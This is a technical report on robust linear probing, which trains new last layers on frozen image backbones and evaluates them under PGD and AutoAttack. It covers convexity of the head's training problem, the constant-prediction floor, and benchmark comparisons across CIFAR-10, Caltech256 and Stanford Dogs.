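# Robust linear probing: how much adversarial robustness a new last layer can extract from frozen features

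## Background: backbones, linear heads and adversarial perturbations

Robust linear probing is a test for trained image classifiers. An experimenter keeps every layer of the network except the last, trains a new last layer, and measures how often the resulting network still classifies images correctly after someone alters them slightly to fool it. Ordinary classifiers do very badly on such images. The test is a way to tell whether they fail because of the features the earlier layers compute or only because of how the last layer adds those features up.

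### A classifier in two parts

A computer stores an image $x$ as a list of numbers, three colour values per pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. All layers of the network up to the last linear one form the *backbone*, a function $f$ that turns the image into a feature vector $f(x)$. The last layer, the *head*, turns that vector into one score per class:

$$s(x) = W f(x) + b$$

Each row of the matrix $W$ holds the weights for one class, $b$ adds a constant to each class's score, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The entries of $f(x)$ are the *penultimate features*. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 of them, so a head for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, has about two million of the network's roughly 25 million parameters.

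A linear head can give a feature positive, negative or near-zero weight for a class, but it can't create new features or access the pixels.

Freezing the backbone means fixing all its parameters and training only $W$ and $b$. For example, the image experiments in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) remove the original output layer, pass each image through the remaining network once, and train only a small head on the resulting vectors. People mostly freeze the backbone because it takes little compute. It is useful in this report because $f$ stays the same, so any change in the classifier's behaviour must come from the head.

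### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ that turns a correctly classified image $x$ into a misclassified one, $x+\delta$. "Small" means within a *perturbation budget* ε, measured in a stated norm. Two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every colour value in the image by at most ε. The usual example is ε = 8/255, which allows each value to move by up to 8 steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. Under the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to the overall size of the perturbation, so the attacker may concentrate the change wherever it does most harm.

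*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed robustness leaderboards that use perturbation budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But an ℓ2 attacker could change a single colour value by 0.5, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

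*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so in practice they run an attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. The attack can miss harmful perturbations, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high score may mean a strong defence or just a weak attack.

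### PGD and AutoAttack

The basic attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the budget and computes how the classifier's loss $L$ (a measure of how wrong its answer is) would respond to a change in each colour value. It moves every value a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls the result back inside the budget, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)$$

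This is the ℓ∞ version of PGD, where $y$ is the true class and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. The gradient runs through the head as well as the backbone, so PGD attacks the whole classifier. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD standard with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They trained on CIFAR-10 with 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, both on the 0–255 scale, and used 20 steps for their hardest test.

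PGD can also fail because of its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss, according to Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true class. The problem with this loss matters for anyone who trains new heads. Multiplying $W$ and $b$ by a thousand leaves every decision unchanged, but it pushes the probability of the predicted class so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. In a published CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein found that the gradient vanished for almost every colour value, and that dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work much better.

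Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and the other with a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. Square Attack uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell comparatively little, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

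This is still the working protocol. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), for example, uses ten-step PGD to pick the best checkpoint during training and AutoAttack for the final score, at ε = 8/255. But AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues built other attack combinations that did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defences in the ℓ∞ norm, and found that the ranking of defences changes considerably with ε.

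### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training looks for the parameters θ, of backbone and head together, that make the average loss on unmodified images as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

This objective does not include the images close to $x$. Mądry and colleagues used it to train a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the network reached 99.2% accuracy. An attack of one gradient step with a large budget of 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

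Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and then an ordinary training step adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed batch. With 7 PGD steps, each update takes about eight forward-backward passes, compared with one in standard training.

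Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unmodified images. Mądry and colleagues' standard training reached 95.2% on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, while their adversarially trained network reached 87.3%, and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Later models have done much better on both measures. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, at ε = 8/255, has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy.

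The first procedure produces a *standard backbone*, and the second produces a *robust backbone*.

Mądry and colleagues give a geometric reason why the second problem is harder. A straight line may separate two groups of points and still cut through the ℓ∞ squares around them, and a boundary that avoids all the squares may have to curve considerably. A linear head can only draw flat boundaries in feature space, so the backbone has to supply any curvature the boundary needs in image space.

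### The ordinary linear probe

Training a linear head on frozen features is an old technique, usually used to study the features themselves. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) took the features $h$ at some layer of a trained network and fitted a classifier $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$ to them, where softmax converts scores into probabilities. They blocked the probe's gradients from reaching the network so that fitting the probe would not change the network. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so it has no poor local minima. If a probe does badly on its own training data, the features are therefore more likely to be the cause than the optimiser.

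On ResNet-50, the ImageNet error of linear probes fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers. No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, so the error fell because the layers rearranged the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A linear probe measures how far this rearrangement has progressed.

One of the technique's two main uses today is to compare backbones. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents an image backbone trained without labels, reports that a linear head on its frozen features reaches 88.4% on ImageNet, against 87.3% for its predecessor. The same comparison includes robustness tests, but these use sketches, corrupted images and deliberately difficult photographs. None of them, including the one with "Adversarial" in its name, involves an attacker who computes a perturbation against the classifier.

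The other use is to find out what information a network represents. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often take a good score as a sign that the information is there and easy to extract, and a poor score as a sign that it is missing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add the standard caution that a good score shows only that the information can be decoded, not that the network uses it. This limits most probing work but could help with adversarial robustness, because a new head might use information that the original head ignores.

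### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supplied the vocabulary for stating this precisely. They work with two classes, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f_j$ from images to real numbers, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

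$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y \cdot f_j(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

It is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ > 0, if a correlation of at least γ remains after the attacker has done the worst the budget allows to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y \cdot f_j(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful but non-robust feature helps a classifier label ordinary images correctly, but an attacker can perturb an image so that the feature favors the wrong class.

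Both definitions use averages, so they don't measure how often a feature's sign is right. Suppose $y \cdot f_j(x)$ equals 2 on a fifth of the images and 0.5 on the rest. The sign is right on every image, and the feature's usefulness is 0.8. If the worst-case perturbations leave the 2s unchanged but lower the 0.5s to −0.25, the correlation falls to 0.2. The feature is still robustly useful, but under attack its sign is right on only a fifth of the images.

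The classifier in this framework is a weighted sum of features:

$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(b + \sum_j w_j f_j(x)\right)$$

This is the two-class version of the linear head. When Ilyas and colleagues build datasets meant to contain only robust features, they write that the features a deep network's classifier uses are exactly its penultimate activations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later brought the definitions even closer to probing in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, where they measure usefulness by the accuracy of a linear head on a trained encoder, and robustness by the accuracy that remains under perturbation.

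Standard training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, because anything that correlates with the label lowers the loss. For example, a network might have one feature with a correlation of 0.8 that an attack can drive to −0.6, and another with a correlation of 0.5 that an attack can only reduce to 0.3. With weights of 1 and $b = 0$, the sum has a correlation of 1.3 on clean images and possibly as low as −0.3 under attack. Setting the first weight to zero, with the features unchanged, lowers the clean correlation to 0.5 but raises the attacked one to 0.3.

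The example generalises. If all weights are non-negative and feature $j$ keeps a correlation of $\gamma_j$ under attack, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y \sum_j w_j f_j(x+\delta)\right] \;\ge\; \sum_j w_j \gamma_j$$

because the attacker has to find one perturbation that works against all the features at once, while the right-hand side grants a separate perturbation for each. A head that puts weight only on robustly useful features therefore produces a score that is itself robustly useful.

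Training a new last layer can fix a different kind of failure, reliance on misleading backgrounds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) examined networks that classify birds partly by whether the background shows land or water. One such network was right 73.8% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background, but 93.7% of the time when the backgrounds were removed, so it had also learned features of the birds themselves. A new last layer, trained on a small set of images where the background did not indicate the type of bird, matched or beat the best existing methods. Adversarial perturbations are harder to defend against than misleading backgrounds because the attacker can choose them after seeing the new head.

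Adversarial training changes the backbone and the head together, so we can't tell from its success which of them needed to change. Robust linear probing tests whether a standard network already computes enough robustly useful features and merely weights them badly. If so, freezing the backbone and fitting a new $W$ and $b$ should make the classifier robust, without the compute-intensive step of adversarially training the backbone.

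## What a robust linear probe measures and how it is run

Whether a new $W$ and $b$ can make a frozen network robust depends on the best head that exists for it. For any single head on a fixed backbone $f$, the robust accuracy is

$$A_\varepsilon(W,b) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\,W f(x+\delta)+b \ \text{ scores } y \text{ highest for every } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\,\right]$$

The *robust linear-probe accuracy* of the backbone is the highest value that any head reaches:

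$$A^{*}_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{W,b}\; A_\varepsilon(W,b)$$

The experimenter picks one head for all images. The attacker, who knows that head, then chooses a separate perturbation for each image's pixels.

Li and colleagues define nearly the same quantity, although their printed formula has a maximum over perturbations where they mean a minimum. But they train their heads on unmodified images, so their scores are for heads that were not optimised for robustness, and the same backbone might support a much more robust head.

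Nobody can compute $A^{*}_\varepsilon(f)$ exactly for a deep network. Training produces one head, whose true robust accuracy is at most $A^{*}_\varepsilon(f)$, and an attack gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. A published score can therefore be above or below $A^{*}_\varepsilon(f)$.

### Similar measurements that give different numbers

Clean probe accuracy is robust accuracy at ε = 0, and it can be high even when robust accuracy at larger ε is close to zero. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, fitted a linear head to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a method that learns features without labels. The classifier was 91.25% accurate on clean images and 0.63% accurate under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255.

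Robustness to changes in the feature vector differs from robustness to changes in the image. Suppose an attacker could add any vector of ℓ2 length $r$ to $f(x)$. Against a two-class head with weights $w$, this attacker can lower the score by at most $r\|w\|_2$, so the worst case is easy to compute. But an attacker who edits the image can only reach vectors of the form $f(x+\delta)$. Suppose the allowed image changes can move one feature by 5 and another by only 0.1. A head that relies on the first feature with a margin of 2 survives every feature change of length 1 but fails against the image attacker. A head that relies on the second with a margin of 0.5 survives the image attacker but fails against some feature changes of length 1.

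The third shortcut is to reuse adversarial images made for the old head. Those images push the features in directions that hurt the old $W$, but a new $W$ may give these directions little weight and be just as vulnerable in others. Mądry and colleagues measured how much weaker an attack can be when it is built for a different model, although they changed the whole network, not just the head. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 86.0% of images correctly when seven-step PGD built the perturbations against a normally trained copy, but only 50.0% when the same attack targeted the network itself.

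### Running the probe

Kim and colleagues call the procedure robust linear evaluation. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, call it adversarial linear probing. Both train the head on the adversarial objective with the backbone fixed:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(W f(x+\delta)+b,\; y\big)\right]$$

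In practice the steps are as follows.

1. Freeze the backbone's weights and its normalisation statistics. Many networks rescale their features by a mean and variance. In training mode, batch normalisation computes these from the current batch and updates stored averages, so $f$ can change even if every weight stays the same.
2. Attach a new linear head, usually with random weights.
3. For each batch, run PGD on the complete network, with the current head in place. Hua and colleagues use seven steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
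4. Pass the perturbed images through the backbone and use the resulting loss to update only $W$ and $b$.
5. After training, discard the old perturbations and attack the finished head from scratch on test images, preferably with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

The chain rule shows what step 3 needs. Let $p$ be the vector of predicted probabilities, $e_y$ the vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and $J_f$ the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. For cross-entropy, the gradient that PGD follows is

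$$\nabla_x L = J_f(x)^{\top}\, W^{\top} (p - e_y)$$

Training an ordinary probe doesn't require $J_f$, so Alain and Bengio could block the gradient at the features. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, does the same in one version of its probe. In a robust probe, blocking the gradient there would leave PGD with no gradient, and the classifier would look far more robust than it is. The experimenter has to freeze the backbone's weights but still let the gradient flow from the loss back to the pixels.

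### Why nobody can store the features in advance

For an ordinary probe, the experimenter needs to run each image through the backbone only once and can then train any number of heads on the saved features. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), for example, extracts the features and then trains five heads per backbone, each for 100 epochs (passes through the data).

A robust probe can't save computation this way because the gradient above depends on $W$. Each update to the head changes the worst perturbation for each image, which changes the feature vector that the head should train on next. Training on features saved from an earlier attack would only make the head robust to perturbations computed for its earlier weights.

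Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, measured training time on Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 object categories, with a large Swin transformer as the backbone. Forty epochs of head training on one GPU took 0.71 hours with ordinary training and 11.98 hours with seven-step PGD, 16.9 times as long. A rough count of passes through the network accounts for most of the increase: ordinary training needs one, while PGD training needs 15, with a forward pass and a backward pass to the pixels for each of the seven attack steps and a final forward pass to train the head. Adversarially training all of the network's parameters took 13.50 hours, so freezing the backbone reduced training time by only 11%.

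Zhao and Bagchi also trained heads with FGSM, an attack that takes a single large gradient step. This cut training time to about 2.3 hours and lowered robust accuracy by 1.1 percentage points at 8/255. These results come from a robust backbone, and a one-step attack may be a worse substitute on a standard one.

### The head's training problem is convex

Robust probing has one mathematical advantage over adversarial training of a whole network. Take one image $x$ and one perturbation δ. Since the backbone is frozen, $z = f(x+\delta)$ is a fixed vector, and the cross-entropy loss of a head $h = (W,b)$ is

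$$\ell_\delta(h) = \log \sum_k e^{\,w_k \cdot z + b_k} \;-\; (w_y \cdot z + b_y)$$

where $w_k$ is the row of $W$ for class $k$. The scores are linear in $W$ and $b$, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a convex function of the scores, so $\ell_\delta$ is convex in $h$.

The adversarial loss on this image is $G(h) = \max_\delta \ell_\delta(h)$. For any two heads $h_0$ and $h_1$ and any λ between 0 and 1,

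$$G\big((1-\lambda)h_0+\lambda h_1\big) \le \max_\delta\big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell_\delta(h_0)+\lambda\,\ell_\delta(h_1)\big] \le (1-\lambda)\,G(h_0)+\lambda\, G(h_1)$$

The first step uses the convexity of each $\ell_\delta$. The second holds because letting the attacker choose a separate δ for each head cannot lower the total. Averaging over images preserves the inequality, so the full objective is convex and any local minimum is a global one. The proof assumes only that $f$ stays fixed.

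Convexity also makes the training step easier to justify. Mądry and colleagues justify taking the gradient at the worst perturbation by Danskin's theorem, which says that this gradient gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. They concede that the theorem's assumptions don't hold for their networks, partly because the networks contain functions with kinks, where no derivative exists. Kinks in the backbone don't matter when training a linear head, because the loss is still smooth in $W$ and $b$. The gradient at the exact worst perturbation gives a flat surface that touches $G$ from below, which is all that standard convex methods need. If PGD instead finds a perturbation whose loss is within η of the maximum, the surface it gives is still never above $G$, and is at most η below it at the current head.

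Nobody knows η. The inner problem, the search over δ, is not concave, because δ passes through the whole backbone before it reaches the head. PGD can therefore stop at a local maximum, and training then minimises a loss smaller than the true adversarial one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is some reassurance, though they note that isolated, much worse perturbations could still exist. A weak inner search lowers robust accuracy at extreme perturbation budgets. When Zhao and Bagchi trained heads at 32/255, the FGSM head reached 5.01% robust accuracy, against 10.88% for the PGD head, under the same ten-step test.

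Even an exact solution would minimise adversarial cross-entropy, which is not the same as maximising robust accuracy. Cross-entropy depends on how much probability the head gives the true class, while accuracy depends only on whether that class ranks first. One image with a loss of 10 adds as much to the average cross-entropy as ten images with a loss of 1. So the head with the lowest adversarial cross-entropy need not attain $A^{*}_\varepsilon(f)$, and its robust accuracy can be much lower.

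### The constant-prediction floor

A head with $W = 0$ and one entry of $b$ larger than the others predicts the same class for every image, so no perturbation can change its answer. With $K$ equally common classes, it is right on $1/K$ of the images, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. This is the *constant-prediction floor*, and $A^{*}_\varepsilon(f)$ cannot be below it for any backbone. If the classes differ in size, the floor is the fraction of images in the most common class.

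Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD became constant predictors, always choosing the same class, although ordinary training gave the same networks good accuracy. One sign of a constant predictor is that its clean and robust accuracy are equal. When Zhao and Bagchi adversarially trained a whole network on Caltech256 at 24/255, both figures were 2.94%.

Yet adversarially trained heads can score far below the 10% robust accuracy that a CIFAR-10 head would get by ignoring the image. Hua and colleagues trained such heads on two standard backbones with the same architecture. Robust accuracy was 0.21% with the backbone trained on ImageNet and 0.00% with CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. These scores could suggest that the optimisation failed.

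A short calculation shows why that doesn't follow. A constant head with nearly equal entries in $b$ gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 1/10. Its loss on every image is

$$-\log \tfrac{1}{10} = \log 10 \approx 2.303$$

and no constant head has a lower average loss on balanced classes. Now imagine a head that, under the worst perturbation of every image, gives the true class a probability just under 1/2 and some wrong class just over 1/2. Its loss is

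$$-\log \tfrac{1}{2} = \log 2 \approx 0.693$$

This head is wrong on every attacked image, so its robust accuracy is 0%, but its loss is less than a third of the constant head's. A perfect optimiser will therefore favour it over the constant head. A loss below log 2 on an image guarantees a correct answer, because the true class then has more than half the probability. But an average loss anywhere from log 2 to log 10 is compatible with a robust accuracy of zero.

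The calculation also gives a check on the optimiser. The head with $W=0$ and $b=0$ has an adversarial loss of exactly $\log K$. Since the problem is convex, a properly trained head should end with an adversarial training loss no higher than that. This holds even with the usual penalty on large weights, which is zero for the zero head. A training loss above $\log K$ means that the optimisation failed. If the loss is below $\log K$ and the accuracy is below $1/K$, the mismatch between cross-entropy and accuracy is enough to explain the score. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, so it's worth reporting the loss as well.

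### Choices that change the score

Hua and colleagues ran an adversarial linear probe on Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of 120 breeds, and got 45.45% robust accuracy. Zhao and Bagchi ran one on the same dataset and got 34.15%. Both groups took an adversarially trained Swin backbone from the same public collection, trained the head with seven-step PGD at 8/255, and tested it with ten-step PGD at the same budget. *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, a 2022 survey of robust pretraining, had already noted that the variety of evaluation protocols makes methods hard to compare, but these two scores differ by 11 points even though the protocols look nearly identical.

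Some choices have larger effects than that. The table lists comparisons that keep the same backbone and change one part of the measurement. Three of them use RoCL, a CIFAR-10 backbone that Kim and colleagues trained without labels to resist perturbations. The attack comparison comes from *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which tested RoCL again.

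| Choice | Backbone and data | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm: ℓ∞ at 8/255, or ℓ2 at 0.5 | RoCL, CIFAR-10 | 40.27% or 63.82% | Kim and colleagues |
| Test budget: 4/255 or 8/255 | robust Swin, Stanford Dogs | 73.5% or 30.9% | Hua and colleagues |
| Attack: 20-step PGD or AutoAttack | RoCL, CIFAR-10 | 39.54% or 28.38% | Fan and colleagues |
| Head training: clean or adversarial | RoCL, CIFAR-10 | 40.27% or 47.69% | Kim and colleagues |

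A head trained against one norm may gain no robustness under another. Kim and colleagues' adversarially trained head did better than the cleanly trained one under the ℓ∞ attack used in its training, but slightly worse under an ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of all the changes (77.31% against 79.21%). The test budget can also change how methods rank. On Stanford Dogs, Hua and colleagues compared linear probing with five methods that adjust some or all of the backbone. Linear probing ranked first at 4/255 and fifth at 8/255. They suspect that the backbone, which was trained at 4/255, provided little robustness at the larger budget. The training budget needs to be reported separately, because a head trained at a large ε tends to have lower clean accuracy.

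Adding PGD steps does not replace testing with a different attack. Kim and colleagues raised the number of steps against RoCL from 20 to 100, and accuracy fell only from 40.27% to 39.74%, whereas AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 11 points in Fan and colleagues' test. The size of the drop under AutoAttack also varies between methods. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Hua and colleagues' linear probe from 37.30% to 26.6%, but that of their fully retrained network only from 59.12% to 54.9%. The choice of attack also accounts for part of the Stanford Dogs discrepancy. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the two groups' heads score 30.9% and 26.3%. Larger head weights in Hua and colleagues' probe would produce this pattern, because they weaken PGD's gradient, but this is a guess.

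If the classifier adds random noise when it makes a prediction, the experimenter should say how the attack handled that noise. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that an earlier robustness result relied on such randomness, and it calls for more careful evaluation. The earlier result was for heads on frozen features of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The 2026 paper's own linear probe on a diffusion model keeps the noise fixed during the attack.

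Adversarial training of the head usually raises the score on backbones that already have some robustness. Fan and colleagues saw gains of 1.6 to 3.6 points on all four backbones they tried. But *Robustness through Cognitive Dissociation Mitigation in Contrastive Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a case where a head trained on clean images did better, so a careful evaluation includes both. TRADES, a common alternative to ordinary adversarial training, adds a penalty to the loss for any difference between the predictions on the clean and perturbed image. In the linear-probe ranking of *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), ordinary adversarial training beats TRADES on one small transformer but loses to it on a ResNet-50. The convexity proof doesn't carry over to TRADES, because the penalty is zero when all weights are zero and can rise and then fall back towards zero as the weights grow,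 which no convex function does.

**Image resizing.** CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, but many backbones expect 224. Hua and colleagues build the enlargement into the model, so the attacker edits the original 3,072 pixel values. An attacker who edits the enlarged image instead controls 150,528 values and can add fine patterns that enlarging a small image would not produce. If the enlargement uses ordinary interpolation, which averages neighbouring pixels, this attacker can also reproduce any attack on the original image within the same ℓ∞ budget, so the true robust accuracy is equal or lower.

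Hua and colleagues keep the epoch that does best on separate validation images. Zhao and Bagchi report the peak robust accuracy on the test set, which favours epochs that scored well by chance, though the bias is probably small because their FGSM-trained heads changed so little between epochs. The size of the test set matters more for their AutoAttack scores, since they ran the attack on 1,000 images and a score of 26.3% therefore has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

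## Adversarially trained heads on standard features

A head trained against PGD on a standard backbone has almost no robust accuracy. Hua and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison by training such heads on backbones with the same architecture but different pretraining.

### Same architecture, different pretraining

Hua and colleagues used two image transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16. The ViT treats an image as a sequence of 16-by-16-pixel patches. Each model had two versions trained on ImageNet, a standard one trained normally and a robust one trained against three-step PGD at 4/255. The ViT also had a CLIP version, trained normally on about two billion captioned images. The researchers trained every head with seven-step PGD and tested it with ten-step PGD, both at 8/255. The table gives clean and robust accuracy in percent.

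| Backbone | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | Caltech256, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, standard | 52.99 / 0.21 | 53.80 / 0.50 |
| ViT, CLIP | 74.88 / 0.00 | 26.06 / 0.54 |
| ViT, robust | 84.42 / 35.81 | 79.35 / 48.22 |
| Swin, standard | 42.13 / 1.62 | 25.92 / 0.60 |
| Swin, robust | 84.16 / 37.30 | 81.79 / 54.47 |

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so 0.21% is 21 images and 0.00% is none. The best result on any standard backbone is 1.62%, and the worst on a robust one is 35.81%. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because Hua and colleagues downloaded the backbones from different sources and the training recipes may differ in other ways. Such differences seem unlikely to explain a gap this large.

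Hua and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on methods that started from the robust Swin. It lowered the linear probe's score on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of tiny photographs, from 25.46% to 18.4%. At the smaller budget of 4/255, the probe scored 65.7% on Caltech256 and 40.4% on CUB200, a set of bird photographs. AutoAttack could hardly have lowered the scores of heads on the standard backbones, which were already close to zero.

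### What the robust backbone contributes

A robust backbone gives some robustness even to a head trained only on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a cleanly trained head on the robust ViT reached 19.87% robust accuracy, and adversarial training of the head raised this to 35.81%. For the robust Swin, it rose from 21.91% to 37.30%. On Caltech256, robust accuracy rose from 32.72% to 48.22% for the ViT and from 47.10% to 54.47% for the Swin. In all four cases, the cleanly trained head had more than half the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training of the head added 7 to 16 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

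Hua and colleagues also looked for a way to predict when a linear probe on a robust backbone will do well. They compared it with full finetuning, which trains all the network's parameters on the new dataset. With clean training, the Swin probe's accuracy was 3% below full finetuning on Caltech256 and 8% below it on CIFAR-10, in relative terms. With adversarial training, the probe's robust accuracy was 11% above full finetuning on Caltech256 but 37% below it on CIFAR-10. Across 51 models on five datasets, the relative differences under clean and adversarial training had a correlation of 0.896. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because they paired every linear probe with every fully finetuned model on the same dataset, so eleven CIFAR-10 models, for example, gave 30 data points. Still, it makes sense that a robust backbone is most useful to a new head when its features already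 suit the new task.

This led them to robust linear initialisation, which first trains a head adversarially on the frozen robust backbone, then uses it as the starting point for adversarial training of more of the network. Starting from this head instead of a random one raised full finetuning's average robust accuracy over five datasets from 40.04% to 46.25%, and its clean accuracy from 76.28% to 84.01%. Under AutoAttack, the average rose from 48.3% to 57.0%, with a perturbation bound of 8/255 for two of the datasets and 4/255 for three. On Stanford Dogs, though, nearly all the benefit came from the head, since full finetuning added only 0.12 points to the linear probe's robust accuracy.

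### Small changes inside a standard backbone

The same study includes methods that adversarially train parts of the backbone together with the head. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small trainable correction to some of them:

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} BAx$$

Here $W_0$ is a frozen weight matrix, $x$ is its layer's input, and $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices whose product has rank at most $r$. Hua and colleagues set both $r$ and the scaling constant $\alpha$ to 16. This adds about 0.6 million trainable parameters to a ViT-B/16, which has 86 million.

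On CIFAR-10, the standard ViT reached 47.68% robust accuracy with LoRA, compared with 0.21% with a linear probe and 50.45% with full finetuning. Training only the head and the network's bias terms (the constants each layer adds to its outputs) gave 31.19%. All these methods also train a linear head, so most of the improvement must come from the changed features. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that the robustness of adversarially finetuned CLIP models depends mostly on the first layers, far from the head.

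The results on Caltech256 are much worse. Full finetuning of the standard ViT reached 25.91%, training the bias terms reached 16.07%, and LoRA reached only 1.07%. LoRA's clean accuracy was 1.01%, so it had hardly learned the task. LoRA can reproduce any linear probe by leaving its correction at zero, and the linear probe had 53.80% clean accuracy, so the cause was probably failed training rather than a limit on what LoRA can represent. With CLIP, LoRA's clean and robust accuracy were both exactly 4.86%, which is what a model would score if it always predicted the same one of Caltech256's larger classes.

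### Could the linear heads have trained badly too?

The low scores alone don't prove that the optimiser failed, because adversarial cross-entropy can favour a head that scores below the constant-prediction floor.

The training loss is more informative. Let $\bar s$ be the average of the $K$ class scores. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents, so every head satisfies

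$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta} L\right] \;\ge\; \log K - \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\big(s_y(x+\delta)-\bar s(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

A loss below $\log K$ therefore requires the true class's score to stay above the mean score across classes, on average over images, after the worst perturbation of each image. With two balanced classes, this amounts to having a robustly useful feature. Conversely, if any head has this property, shrinking its weights far enough brings its loss below $\log K$. So if training on a frozen backbone truly converges and the loss is still $\log K$, no linear combination of the features is robustly useful on the training images.

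Shrinking also explains how a head can have a nearly optimal adversarial loss and still have accuracies like 52.99% and 0.21%. Multiplying all of a head's parameters by one millionth brings its adversarial loss very close to $\log K$ without changing any predictions. Hua and colleagues don't give the training losses of their heads on standard backbones, so we can't tell how close those heads were to the optimum.

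Some details of the training suggest that they weren't very close. Hua and colleagues tried four learning rates between 0.05 and 1 for the linear probe, and on three of their five datasets the best rate was the lowest or highest they tried. Their optimiser, AdamW, can move every weight by roughly the learning rate in a single step. A ViT-B/16 head has 768 weights per class, so if the features are around 1 in size, one step at a rate of 0.05 could shift a class score by as much as 38. Steps that large make it hard to settle on small weights, although the learning rate falls towards zero by the end of training.

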